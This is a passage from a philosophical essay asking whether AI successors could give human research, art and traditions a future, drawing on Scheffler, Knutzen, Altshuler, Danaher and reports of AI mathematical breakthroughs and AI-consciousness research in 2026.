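To show that progress matters separately from well-being, Knutzen supposes that future science will make nobody better off. Even then, he finds it meaningful that people might one day discover how common intelligent life is in the universe. He also imagines a choice between a long future in which culture hardly develops and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. If average well-being is the same in both, the long future contains more total well-being, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

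In his view, not every worthy goal gives us a reason to keep the human story going. We ought to make sure that nobody goes hungry, for example, but that requires us only to feed whoever exists, not to ensure that there will be people to feed. The goals he sets aside are largely those that would have no beneficiaries if humans disappeared. AI heirs could finish the goals he does rely on, such as understanding nature.

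Knutzen's account therefore suits AI heirs better than Scheffler's does, although Knutzen writes of future *human beings* carrying the baton forward. It doesn't matter to him which human beings they are. If we want someone to understand nature, it is hard to see why that someone must be human. But if we want to be the ones who understand it, AI heirs could achieve this goal only if they counted as members of our team.

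Our successors would also have to understand the science they produce. Knutzen considers the worry that scientific progress might seem pointless if it benefited no one, like people forming a chain of lights that makes a beautiful pattern from space, where nobody will ever see it. He replies that science is a project organized around a real value, which people take part in and can care about. That reply would not apply to an unconscious machine that printed a complete physics after the last human died, which would be much like the chain of lights.

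In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) objects that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, it gives us reasons to prevent extinction that are quite different from those Knutzen describes. People find meaning in painting or in looking after a sick parent, even when there may be no goal to complete. By analogy, AI heirs who made art and cared for each other could have a meaningful history without finishing anything of ours.

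Progress-value can also run out. Knutzen accepts that if humanity had completed all its important projects, extinction would no longer be bad in this way, though it might be bad in others. Very capable heirs would reach that point sooner.

### Debts to the past

Another argument about unfinished business concerns what we owe the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue that deliberately causing our own extinction would wrong the forebears who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. They address people who think an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and who may therefore see nothing wrong with an extinction that everyone alive has agreed to.

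Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is dying, and a stranger called Michael gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. They expect us to feel that Jeff has wronged Michael, even though Michael had no duty to help.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, finds the idea of realizing the benefits of a sacrifice ambiguous. She also denies that we can betray the trust of people with whom we never had an agreement. If you give your neighbors a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they remodel the kitchen instead, she thinks they have not betrayed your trust.

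Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbors do betray you but may have an adequate excuse, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice too. They add that sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, so whether we have an actual obligation depends on how worthwhile the earlier sacrifice would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well helping fits with burdens we are already inclined to bear.

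A humanity that became infertile by accident would not be squandering anything. But if AI heirs could make past sacrifices more worthwhile without too great a burden, the argument would give the last generation some reason to build them. The strength of that reason again depends on who was supposed to benefit. During the siege of Leningrad, botanists starved to death while guarding a collection of edible seeds for future harvests. AI heirs could keep the seeds viable for centuries, but they would not need the food. They could use a star catalogue, so they would do more to make worthwhile the sacrifice of an astronomer who ruined her eyesight compiling one.

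Knutzen doubts that duties to the past explain why extinction would be bad. AI heirs raise another difficulty, because Kaczmarek and Beard are concerned with goods that a sacrifice made possible, and heirs who could chart the whole sky again in an afternoon might never open the astronomer's catalogue.

### The superfluity argument

The same thought threatens work that people are doing now. As an argument, it runs as follows:

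1. AI successors will soon do our work better than we can.
2. Work that someone else would soon do anyway adds little.
3. So our present work adds little, and it loses its point.

In the infertile world, a researcher loses heart because nobody will come after her. Superior successors would give her work a future, but she still loses heart because they will be too good for her to have anything to contribute to it.

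The first premise has become hard to dispute in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane grows more slowly than *n* to any fixed power greater than 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted this by finding arrangements in which the number grows like *n* to the power 1 + 10⁻³⁸, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the power to about 1.014, so at that stage a person could still greatly improve on the machine's result. Six months later Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

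Human successors would also have done most of our work eventually, and probably better. Physics students now understand mechanics more clearly than Newton did, yet nobody thinks Newton wasted his time. So the argument that AI heirs would make our work superfluous depends heavily on their surpassing it soon. Danaher's condition that heirs stay close to human ability would give us more time before that happened, though heirs no cleverer than us might still overtake us if there were billions of them and they never slept.

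The value of our work depends partly on how much later our successors would have done it. Suppose a cure for some disease will help 1,000 people a year. A researcher who brings it forward by ten years helps 10,000 people who would otherwise have gone without. If AI successors would have found the same cure a week after she did, she helps only about 19 people (1,000 × 7/365).

A doctor who saved nineteen people could rightly be proud. But if the cure took the researcher twenty years, she could probably have helped more people by becoming a nurse. So for work of this kind, the second premise gives her a reason to change jobs rather than to despair.

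She also does not know when the successors will arrive. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they would find the cure a week after her and a 10 percent chance that they would need another ten years. On average, she would help 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 10,000 people, or about 1,017. Nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. A researcher who thinks AI will probably overtake her can still have good reason to carry on in case it does not.

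### Making a difference and being part of the history

If nobody is waiting to use a proof, there may be no patients to count. In that case, the second premise must mean that a contribution's only value is the difference it makes to what people know and when they know it. An event in November 2026 shows what is wrong with this view.

Valiant's conjecture, an open problem since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. It says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later the same day. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound, but the theorem would have been proved that day even if one of the two companies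 had never worked on it. Judged by the difference it made, each proof added very little. Yet together they settled a question that had been open for nearly fifty years, which would be strange if each were nearly worthless.

People who care about a discovery seem to value being part of how it actually happened, even if it would have happened without them. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so biology would have had the idea without Darwin, but Darwin still has his place in its history. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. Every runner shares in the win, including those who die long before the finish, and their share would be no smaller if a reserve could have run just as fast.

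The comparison with a relay race fits less well when the successors are superior. If the last runner is so fast that she goes back to the start and runs the whole course herself without taking the baton, the earlier runners did not help to win. Unlike her, AI systems have so far relied on their predecessors, learning mathematics largely from what humans had written, so the mathematicians who wrote it contributed to what these systems achieve. Someone who proves a small lemma next year can be less sure of contributing, because perhaps no person or machine will ever need it.

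The German sociologist Max Weber argued in "Science as a Vocation", a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, that scientists should want later work to surpass their own. He thought that a truly accomplished work of art never goes out of date, whereas every scientific achievement raises new questions, and a scientist knows that her results will be obsolete in ten, twenty or fifty years. By this standard, she should hope for better successors.

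But Weber's scientists become obsolete because other people build on their work. Successors who didn't build on ours would surpass us only as a train surpasses a cyclist on a nearby road. Weber was also less comfortable with endless progress than this part of the lecture suggests. He asked why anyone should devote a life to something that never ends, and he took seriously Tolstoy's view that such progress robs death, and therefore life, of meaning.

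Knutzen argues that anyone who thinks it important to understand nature should be glad when someone understands it, and he finds it "strangely narcissistic" to worry mainly about one's own small contribution. This is a good reply to the superfluity argument, because a person who wants an answer more than she wants credit gains something when a machine finds it. Some loss remains, though, because she may also want to take part in finding it, just as a man who has spent a year planning his sister's wedding wants to be there when it happens.

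### Understanding for oneself

People also do intellectual work because they want to understand something themselves. Students have been proving Pythagoras's theorem for more than two thousand years, mostly without adding anything to it. Euclid's proof doesn't make their work superfluous, because each student still has to come to understand the theorem.

Some mathematicians regard this as the main purpose of their subject. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, and argues that human understanding could grow deeper even as new results depend on it less. But he thinks that if academic mathematics fails to adapt, human understanding could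 stall, and possibly mathematical progress with it.

A finished proof can leave much to understand. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 372 results, including an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper unreadable without AI help and its construction completely new and bizarre. She still thought that a proof using a more natural construction might exist, and that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". A machine achieved her goal if she wanted someone to settle the conjecture, but if she wanted to see why it is true, she had new material and plenty left to do.

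This reply to the superfluity argument works only for people whose aim is understanding. A cancer researcher may love biology, but it would be monstrous for her to withhold a machine's cure from patients so that she could enjoy finding her own.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" whose technology can do almost everything that people now do for the sake of some result. The problem extends beyond jobs to leisure. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brain. Understanding would still matter, but the effort to gain it would be superfluous.

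Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes if they adopted goals that count only when reached by their own efforts, like a climber who refuses a helicopter. But that would make their work more like a game, and Scheffler thinks moves in a game matter very little outside it. People might be busy and contented without regaining the sense that their work was important.

Mathematicians can already choose to work without AI. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) has a section on "AI-vegan mathematicians" and asks colleagues to respect people who make this choice. But others can easily spoil it. One young researcher describes a lab that had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way and presented its progress to a visiting student. The student later sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof.

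Aaronson rejects demands that nobody use AI on open problems. He thinks they serve mathematicians' careers rather than the public, and that anyone should be free to solve a mathematical problem. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he grants that something would be lost if certain jobs all passed to AI, but asks what fraction of people are needed for them now. He says most people already find meaning in family, community, art, music and food. That is a fair point about discovery, but it is less comforting if AI also takes over the ordinary work through which people are useful to each other, because many people with no interest in proving theorems still want to be needed.

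### What mathematicians felt in 2026

Scheffler had to guess how people would react to losing the future of their work. Mathematicians have now reacted to something like the superfluity argument, in a case uncomplicated by the end of humanity. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes their grief and anger at the change.

Individual reactions are more mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a result in an area that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student, and that had led to some of his proudest work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) reports a complicated mix of feelings, including amazement, and says that he cares deeply about the answers to the questions OpenAI had settled. Aaronson mentions two consolations for Moshkovitz. She had always believed the Unique Games Conjecture when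 many colleagues doubted it, and everyone else who cares about solving sharply stated problems is now in the same position. The second helps because people care about their place among their peers as well as about the answer.

The largest collection of such reactions is *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) found that 69.9 percent thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. That figure is about careers, and people who expect nobody to pay them can leave a field they value as much as ever. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 percent expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

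The written comments address the question of worth more directly. One person found it hard to do research when it felt as if "none of the individual work will matter much in the future". Another felt that AI had made papers written before it arrived less valuable, because a model could probably now produce many of them in one attempt. This second worry is mistaken if what matters is being part of the actual history, because a machine that can repeat the work in 2026 does not change who did it first.

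A third respondent had written up several proofs that AI discovered. The results were nice and looked good on a CV, but the respondent was not proud of them and missed the experience of working them out.

The survey cannot show how common these feelings are, because invitations spread through mailing lists and word of mouth. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. Almost everyone also answered before OpenAI's October 6 release.

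Institutions have begun to reward understanding more directly. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture", which centers on who proved what first, and want universities to judge candidates more by talks and discussion. STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers each and must make a video of twenty to thirty minutes about each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear on screen and show a personal understanding of the work, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

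The organizers had practical motives. They feared being flooded with papers and hearing talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions. STOC still lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. This increase is weak evidence that theorists have kept their enthusiasm, because papers have become much easier to produce. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human, so an AI that had proved a theorem and could explain it better than anyone would still need a person to present it.

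## Audiences, recognition and appreciation

A mathematician can prove a theorem just to understand it herself, but a playwright usually wants somebody to watch the play. Scheffler notes that people take up many creative and scholarly projects with "an actual or imagined audience" in mind, even when the work has no practical use. He is unsure what these people would do if humanity were about to end, since audiences would not disappear at once. He asks whether historians, theoretical physicists and anthropologists would all carry on as before, and answers "Perhaps". If such people need a later audience, AI heirs might be that audience, but only if they can respond to the work as its maker hoped.

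### Why the audience should come later

Susan Wolf thinks artists and scholars in the infertile world would probably keep working. *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a blogger's reading notes, reports her point that many of them hope only to contribute something small to their own generation. According to the same notes, Harry Frankfurt thinks we need other people, living now or later, to be aware of us in some way. A novelist in the infertile world could keep finding readers for decades, so neither Wolf nor Frankfurt would expect her to stop writing. Frankfurt also thinks that making art is fulfilling in itself.

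In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island with writing materials. Frankfurt knows that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death, before anyone can find it. Altshuler suspects that most of us wouldn't write a response to Scheffler in that situation, even if we found the subject interesting and couldn't think it through without writing. Writing is hard work, and someone can still believe that philosophy is valuable while losing the will to produce more of it. Pretending to have readers wouldn't help much, because it is difficult to perform for an audience you know will never exist.

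Altshuler also thinks that an achievement is incomplete without an audience. He takes from Aristotle the idea that people who seek honor want it from competent judges and for the right reasons, and he adds that receiving such honor is part of being worthy of it. That last claim goes too far. Emily Dickinson published about ten of her nearly 1,800 poems, and the rest were already good when her sister found them after her death. But her success was plausibly incomplete while they lay unread.

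The island has no other people on it, so the example cannot show that an audience has to live in the future. Altshuler's best reason for thinking that it does is that only lasting approval can distinguish good work from a fad. A novelist whose friends all love her book may wonder whether anyone will love it once those friends are dead. Altshuler also agrees with Scheffler that creative work is partly a contribution to a continuing conversation.

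On Kauppinen's account, work of this kind needs only a realistic prospect that later people will appreciate it. AI heirs could therefore give a novelist a reason to write even if they never read her book, as long as they might well have read it and were able to appreciate it.

### Four kinds of reception

People can mean several things when they say that a work has found an audience. They can mean that someone has stored a copy safely, or that someone has interpreted the work correctly, working out what it means and how its parts fit together. They can also mean that someone has enjoyed it, in a wide sense that includes grief at a tragedy as well as laughter at a farce, or that someone has recognized the maker's achievement, seeing that a particular person did something difficult well.

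Any of these can happen without the others. The earliest printed edition of *Hamlet*, from 1603, was unknown to scholars until a copy turned up in 1823. A bored student can explain the play well enough to pass an exam. A child who can't follow half the lines may still cry when Ophelia dies, and a rival playwright may see the skill in the graveyard scene and still dislike everything about it.

Makers also want different things from their audiences. Scheffler's historian of the Bulgarian military wants later scholars to understand his findings and correct his mistakes, and may not mind if nobody enjoys reading his work. A comedian needs the audience to laugh, and has failed if nobody does, even if scholars can explain every joke.

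### A critic that feels nothing

Suppose the heirs include a system that has no experiences but stores *Hamlet* perfectly and writes excellent criticism of it. Its essays trace Shakespeare's sources, resolve disputed lines and explain why Hamlet jokes with a gravedigger. The system interprets the play well if interpretation means producing true and illuminating statements about it, but not if interpretation requires consciously grasping what the play is about.

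The historian might be fairly content with such a successor, because it could check his dates and combine his findings with other evidence, but the comedian would get nothing from it.

The system also learns to identify heartbreaking scenes from what people have written about them, much as a colorblind decorator might learn which paints her customers call warm. It can be right or wrong about what will move people while they are alive, but after the last human dies, its remarks about heartbreak describe a reaction that nobody has.

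Recognition is harder to judge. The system could correctly work out that hardly any other playwright of 1600 could have written the soliloquies. Some makers want this kind of recognition. An inventor may care that the patent register credits her, even though being listed there involves no admiration. But most artists who hope for recognition hope for admiration, which is partly a feeling, so a system without feelings could not give it to them.

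### A mind that never had a body

Suppose that an heir is conscious and has feelings, but has never had a body, a childhood or a fear of death. It may delight in the puns and pity Ophelia, but much of the play will still be strange to it. In the graveyard, Hamlet holds the skull of a jester who used to carry him on his back, and the smell and the memory make him feel sick. An heir that was never carried as a child can learn why this scene affects people, but it has little experience of its own to compare with it.

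Human readers also have to go beyond their own experience. Few have had an uncle who murdered their father, so they draw on lesser griefs and betrayals to understand *Hamlet*. A bodiless mind could do the same if it had something to lose, such as a colleague that could be switched off or memories that could be erased. A reader doesn't have to consider death a misfortune, either. Danaher, who counts himself an Epicurean, holds that being dead does a person no harm, and this doesn't disqualify him from enjoying the play. But he grew up among people who dread death, and he knows what they fear.

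Giving AI heirs humanlike bodies, as Danaher suggests, would help here, though the graveyard scene counts against his view that art has little to do with biology. Without a body, the mind might still be a very good audience for a proof or a chess problem.

### Whether the heirs have to be conscious

Crocker thinks the case of AI heirs depends "almost entirely" on whether artificial consciousness is possible. He doesn't argue for this, but his example of aliens who debate *Hamlet* helps explain it, because their debates would be little comfort if none of them wanted to know the answer.

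He still overstates the point. Artificial consciousness might be possible, but our actual heirs might lack it. Consciousness is also not enough to make an audience. Altshuler suggests that people in the infertile world might work to save other species, whose survival would be a weak replacement for that of human successors. Some of these animals, such as rhinos, are presumably conscious, but they could not appreciate a play.

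Danaher is less worried about consciousness, though he agrees that it is probably valuable for future generations to be conscious. He argues that we never know for certain whether another human is conscious. We assume it by analogy with ourselves or infer it from behavior, and he would do the same for artificial offspring. He says the chance that they feel nothing should trouble us no more than the chance that all future humans will be philosophical zombies, imaginary beings who behave like conscious people but have no experiences.

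The analogy is much stronger for humans, though. A woman who wonders whether her daughter is conscious knows that the girl has a brain like her own, which developed in the same way. An artificial heir might resemble humans only in its behavior. And a system trained on human writing may talk about grief as people do because it has learned how people talk.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that language models report experiences when prompts direct them to their own processing. It also cites earlier work in which models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) endorsed statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness" with 90 to 95 percent consistency, higher than for any political or philosophical attitude tested. This was true even of base models, which have only learned to predict text. Few people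 would conclude from these results alone that the models were conscious.

A novelist who wants readers to feel something doesn't get what they want if readers only behave as if they feel it, even if the novelist never finds out. Danaher could answer that we will never discover our mistake if an unfeeling critic behaves just like a feeling one, but this is no more comforting than Scheffler's pill for inducing false belief in a human future.

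In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler asks what a future of unconscious successors would be worth. He grants that some goods, such as knowledge and excellence, might not require experience. Then he imagines that you could greatly extend your life, but would spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might acquire encyclopedic knowledge or learn to play the piano brilliantly. You might finish an ambitious novel, but neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. Erler thinks few of us would want those years.

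He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Each keeps advancing its own scientific, moral or cultural field, with no conscious observer to notice. He doubts that there is much value in this. The sleepwalker case is about what would be good for you, so someone could accept it and still think the unread novel worth finishing for its own sake. The AlphaZero case is more relevant to audiences, and it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have one. An unconscious system could still be useful as a librarian if conscious readers might arrive later.

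Altshuler has another reason to require consciousness. He thinks people want to leave traces partly so that something of themselves continues, and that a trace achieves this only by causing further experiences in others. The unfeeling critic has no experiences, so its attention to a work would not let anything of the maker continue.

### What research on AI consciousness can say

Researchers have tried to find better evidence than what AI systems say about themselves. Butlin and colleagues developed a common method, which checks whether an AI system has features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they concluded that current systems do not appear to be conscious but that people might design future systems with some of the relevant features. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*,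 Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined a range of theories and found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though it was not decisive and was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems.

The method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that some scientists instead trace consciousness to features of living organisms that are not computations, which would mean that current AI systems are not conscious.

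In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on such assumptions. They sort theories by whether they locate consciousness in behavior, computation, a system's physical pattern of causes, the organism, or the organism together with its surroundings. They then calculate how likely a system is to be conscious, given a person's confidence in each kind of theory and interpretation of the evidence. For current language models, the results range from below 1 percent to about 80 percent. They warn that this range shows only how sensitive the result is to assumptions. In their model, evidence about a system's fine-grained organization counts for more than surface evidence, which is a problem for anyone who, like Danaher, would rely on behavior.

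*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 1 percent chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25 percent for 2034 and 70 percent for 2100. If Kauppinen is right that a novelist needs only a realistic prospect of readers, a 70 percent chance might be enough, but 1 percent would not. The novelist would also need the conscious systems to outlast humanity and take an interest in novels.

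### Better judges and stranger ones

If honor should come from competent judges, a mind superior to ours might seem the best audience, since it could find every flaw in a proof and notice every echo in a poem. But it might also find our best work childish and treat it as parents treat their children's drawings, which they display but don't admire as they would a Rembrandt.

A mind superior to ours could still recognize a human achievement. In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. Racehorses take well under two, but anyone who knows what human legs can do can still see how good his run was. Similarly, a superior mind that knew how little a person can remember, and how slowly we write, could be amazed by *Hamlet* even if it could produce something better in a second. It might not enjoy the play, though, since knowing how hard something was to make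 does not make it interesting.

A very alien mind might admire our work for the wrong reasons. If it loved *Hamlet* only for the spacing of the vowels, Shakespeare would have a devoted audience for something he may never have thought about. Human audiences also admire works for reasons other than the ones their makers had in mind. The painter of an altarpiece in 1450 wanted people to pray in front of it, and atheists now admire it in museums for its color. They miss much of what the painter cared about, but he chose the color on purpose, and he might well have preferred their admiration to having no audience. An alien that responded to the plot or the jokes in *Hamlet* would be in a similar position.

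Human readers ignore most books, but AI heirs who could quickly read everything would get to the forgotten ones too. Their attention would mean less, though, because part of the pleasure of having a reader is that she chose your book when she could have been doing something else.

Even a huge AI audience might be smaller than it looks. Chandaria and colleagues mention the philosopher David Chalmers's question about how many conscious subjects one AI system would support. There might be one for the whole model, one for each machine that runs it, or one for each conversation. A million copies with the same taste could also agree about a novel without confirming each other's judgment, just as a second copy of a newspaper doesn't confirm the first. Agreement among a dozen heirs who disagreed about other things would give a novelist better evidence that her book is more than a fad.

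### Appreciation by design

Danaher wants artificial offspring to share our broad outlook, so their makers would have to build in some taste for the things we care about. In nineteenth-century Paris, theaters hired a group called the claque to applaud on cue. An heir designed to love our plays might seem no better an audience than the claque.

But people don't freely choose their sensibilities either. Evolution gave us an ear for rhythm, and schools make children read Shakespeare in the hope that some of them will come to love it. If such influences made appreciation worthless, no human audience would count, but a former pupil's love of *Hamlet* still has worth even though a teacher encouraged it.

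What the designers build into an heir matters more. They could give it a capacity to respond to tragedy and let it read what it likes, or they could make it adore *Hamlet* whatever the play contains. One way to tell the difference would be to replace the third act with a shopping list. An heir with a real sensibility would be dismayed, but one built to adore *Hamlet* would admire it as much as before. That admiration fails Aristotle's test because it doesn't depend on how good the play is, and it would fail even if the heir were conscious and enjoyed the play.

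Fixed praise would also fail to help the people it was meant to encourage. Altshuler's novelist wants lasting approval because it shows that her work is good and not just fashionable. Approval that cannot change is no evidence of that, as she would know if she had ordered it herself, so she has more reason to hope for heirs who might decide that her book is bad.

Systems that learn from human writing can pick up praise for *Hamlet* from four centuries of critics, without anyone designing them to praise it. Their praise may therefore only repeat what the critics said. A neglected manuscript would be a better test than a famous play. If the heirs found a box of unsigned poems that no critic had ever mentioned, and picked out the few that were as good as Dickinson's, they could not have copied that judgment from us.

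## Whether AI systems can take part in human traditions

Some of what people value needs successors who do more than appreciate it. Altshuler's Cajun cook wants her cooking tradition to continue, so she would get little comfort from heirs who admired her recipes but never cooked.

Scheffler defines traditions as "human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what is valued" beyond the life of any one person or generation. He thinks people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as custodians of values that will someday belong to their successors. AI heirs could be those successors only if they can take part too, and the word "human" in the definition might seem to rule that out.

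### What a tradition gives its members

In an earlier essay, "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler asks how a tradition can give anyone a reason to act. *Scheffler*, a University of Notre Dame course page on the essay, presents the question as a dilemma. Suppose a woman lights candles every Friday evening because her tradition calls for it. If her reason is only that people have done so before, it is a bad one, because we would then have a reason to repeat everything anyone has ever done. If her reason is that the candles express something good, such as a day of rest, the tradition seems to add nothing to that good.

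Scheffler answers with twelve considerations, many of which apply only if the tradition actually exists. Some are practical. A tradition helps people coordinate, saves them from deciding everything afresh, stores more experience than anyone could gather in one life, and helps them apply vague ideals. People may also value the tradition itself, as they value a cathedral, or keep it up out of loyalty to others who cared about it. Or it may have shaped them so deeply that they stand for its values.

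The other five concern time. We can go back to a house but not to last year, so Scheffler calls us "homeless in time". A man who orders the same coffee and pastry at the same café every morning gets a little relief from this, because his routine links one day to the next. A tradition does the same on a larger scale. The woman with the candles does what others did before she was born and will do after she dies, as part of what Scheffler calls a custodial chain. He thinks this makes her life seem more significant and her death less so.

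AI heirs could have several of these reasons. Stored experience and guidance would be useful to any newcomer, and heirs who had known the last humans might feel loyal to them. Human traditions have also shaped any system that learned from human writing, though thousands did so at once, and some contradict each other. The reasons about time apply less well. A mind that could last for ten thousand years, or be restored from a backup, might not feel homeless in time, and it would have less need for later custodians.

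Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, objects that the twelve considerations explain why people follow traditions but do not show that it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake. Many of the benefits give people reason to value a tradition as a means to something else, and one of them, a sense of continuity, can also come from belonging to a family. This objection matters less for the question about heirs, because the cook hopes for successors who are moved by the reasons that move her, whether or not anyone can prove that everyone ought to be.

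### Whether the word "human" is essential

Scheffler had only human traditions to describe, but he explains their purpose without mentioning a species. Other beings might also want to preserve what they value. Crocker's aliens, who argue with old people about *Hamlet*, seem to have joined a human practice without becoming human. On this reading, traditions are called "human" only because humans are the ones who have had them so far.

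The mathematician Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, takes a stricter view of his own subject, calling mathematics "by definition a human practice" that ceases to exist as soon as no humans are doing it. He compares it to dance, music and cooking, which developed alongside the rest of human life because they brought people joy and drew them closer together. He answers students' fear that AI will explain mathematics better than people can by arguing that AI cannot, by definition, be better than humans at "the activity of human beings talking to one another".

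That is true, but a definition does not settle how much the difference matters. If AI heirs kept proving theorems after we died out, we could agree not to call their work mathematics, but a mathematician in the infertile world would still have to decide whether it gave her own work a future. Aougab's remarks about joy and closeness are a better argument because they give us a reason to want humans to keep doing mathematics, though they do not show that nobody else could join in. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) also want to protect human mathematics, but they regard human participation as historically contingent and accept that the practice might one day continue without us.

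### Joining without descent

As Kumar notes, Scheffler leaves open how a person has to be related to a tradition before it gives her reasons. Five conditions seem reasonable:

- She grasps the practice well enough to handle cases nobody has taught her.
- She treats its past as giving her reasons, as the woman with the candles does.
- She acts as a custodian, taking trouble to keep the practice in good order for whoever comes next.
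- She answers to other participants, who can correct her and whom she can correct.
- She has standing to help revise the practice, so the others have to take her proposals seriously.

People meet these conditions to different degrees. A choirboy takes part in church music although he doesn't choose the hymns. Still, a tradition that nobody could revise would be unhealthy. The Last Analogue's blog essay *When the Answer Arrives Early* recounts that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called a living tradition "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about what the tradition is good for.

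Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, similarly describes mathematics as a conversation over millennia, with a flurry of activity when a new approach appears and long silences while people digest what others have said. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise says that being a mathematician includes helping to form, criticize and revise the field's judgments.

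None of the five conditions requires shared ancestry. In the twelfth century, a convert to Judaism named Obadiah asked the legal scholar Maimonides whether he could say "God of our fathers" in his prayers, since his ancestors had not been Jews. Maimonides told him to say it like everyone else, because Abraham is the father of all who convert. Immigrants can also change the traditions they find, as Irving Berlin, a Jewish immigrant from the Russian Empire, did when he wrote "White Christmas".

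People who revive a dead language have no native speakers to accept them as fellow speakers. Cornish had died out as a community language by about 1800, and enthusiasts revived it in the twentieth century from old plays and word lists. They argued for decades about spelling and about which century's Cornish to learn, and because no native speaker could settle these questions, they had to answer to each other.

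All these newcomers were human and came from another human tradition. Their cases show that a participant does not need the right ancestors, but they leave open whether a participant has to be human.

### Archives and imitators

A library that holds every Cornish manuscript meets none of the five conditions. Hadari and Koberda make the same point about mathematics, arguing that people can preserve everything a tradition has produced without preserving the conditions in which it develops. Imitation is harder to distinguish from participation, because a good imitator can also handle new cases.

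Several recent works hold that language models only imitate. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people can make sense of a model's words within their own practices, but the model does not share those practices. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes taking part in norms from being a tool that people use within them. For example, people may consult a dictionary when they argue over a word, but the dictionary does not take part in the argument. The paper holds that taking part requires experience, accountability and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something).

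*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports a related view from Pinell, who draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Pinell thinks current models lack four things: grounding in the world, real understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. The last two are poor reasons to keep AI out of a tradition, because every newcomer lacks them before being let in. A lack of understanding would be a much better reason, though future AI heirs might not have this defect.

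In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) imagine a system whose definitions, conjectures and proofs look just like those of human mathematicians. They argue that a system that predicts what mathematicians find interesting today would miss how their interests change. Even if people kept it up to date, they argue, it would produce theorems for the wrong reasons, because the theorems would not grow out of a deepening understanding of earlier ideas. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that an AI proof is valuable only insofar as it stimulates human mathematicians.

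The first problem seems less serious now that an AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that surprised a leading expert. The second depends on whether the system understands anything. If it does, its theorems could come from that understanding, as human theorems do. Weatherall and Wolfson also stress that mathematics is a group activity, and machines that understood and built on each other's ideas might be doing mathematics in that sense too.

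### Mathematics

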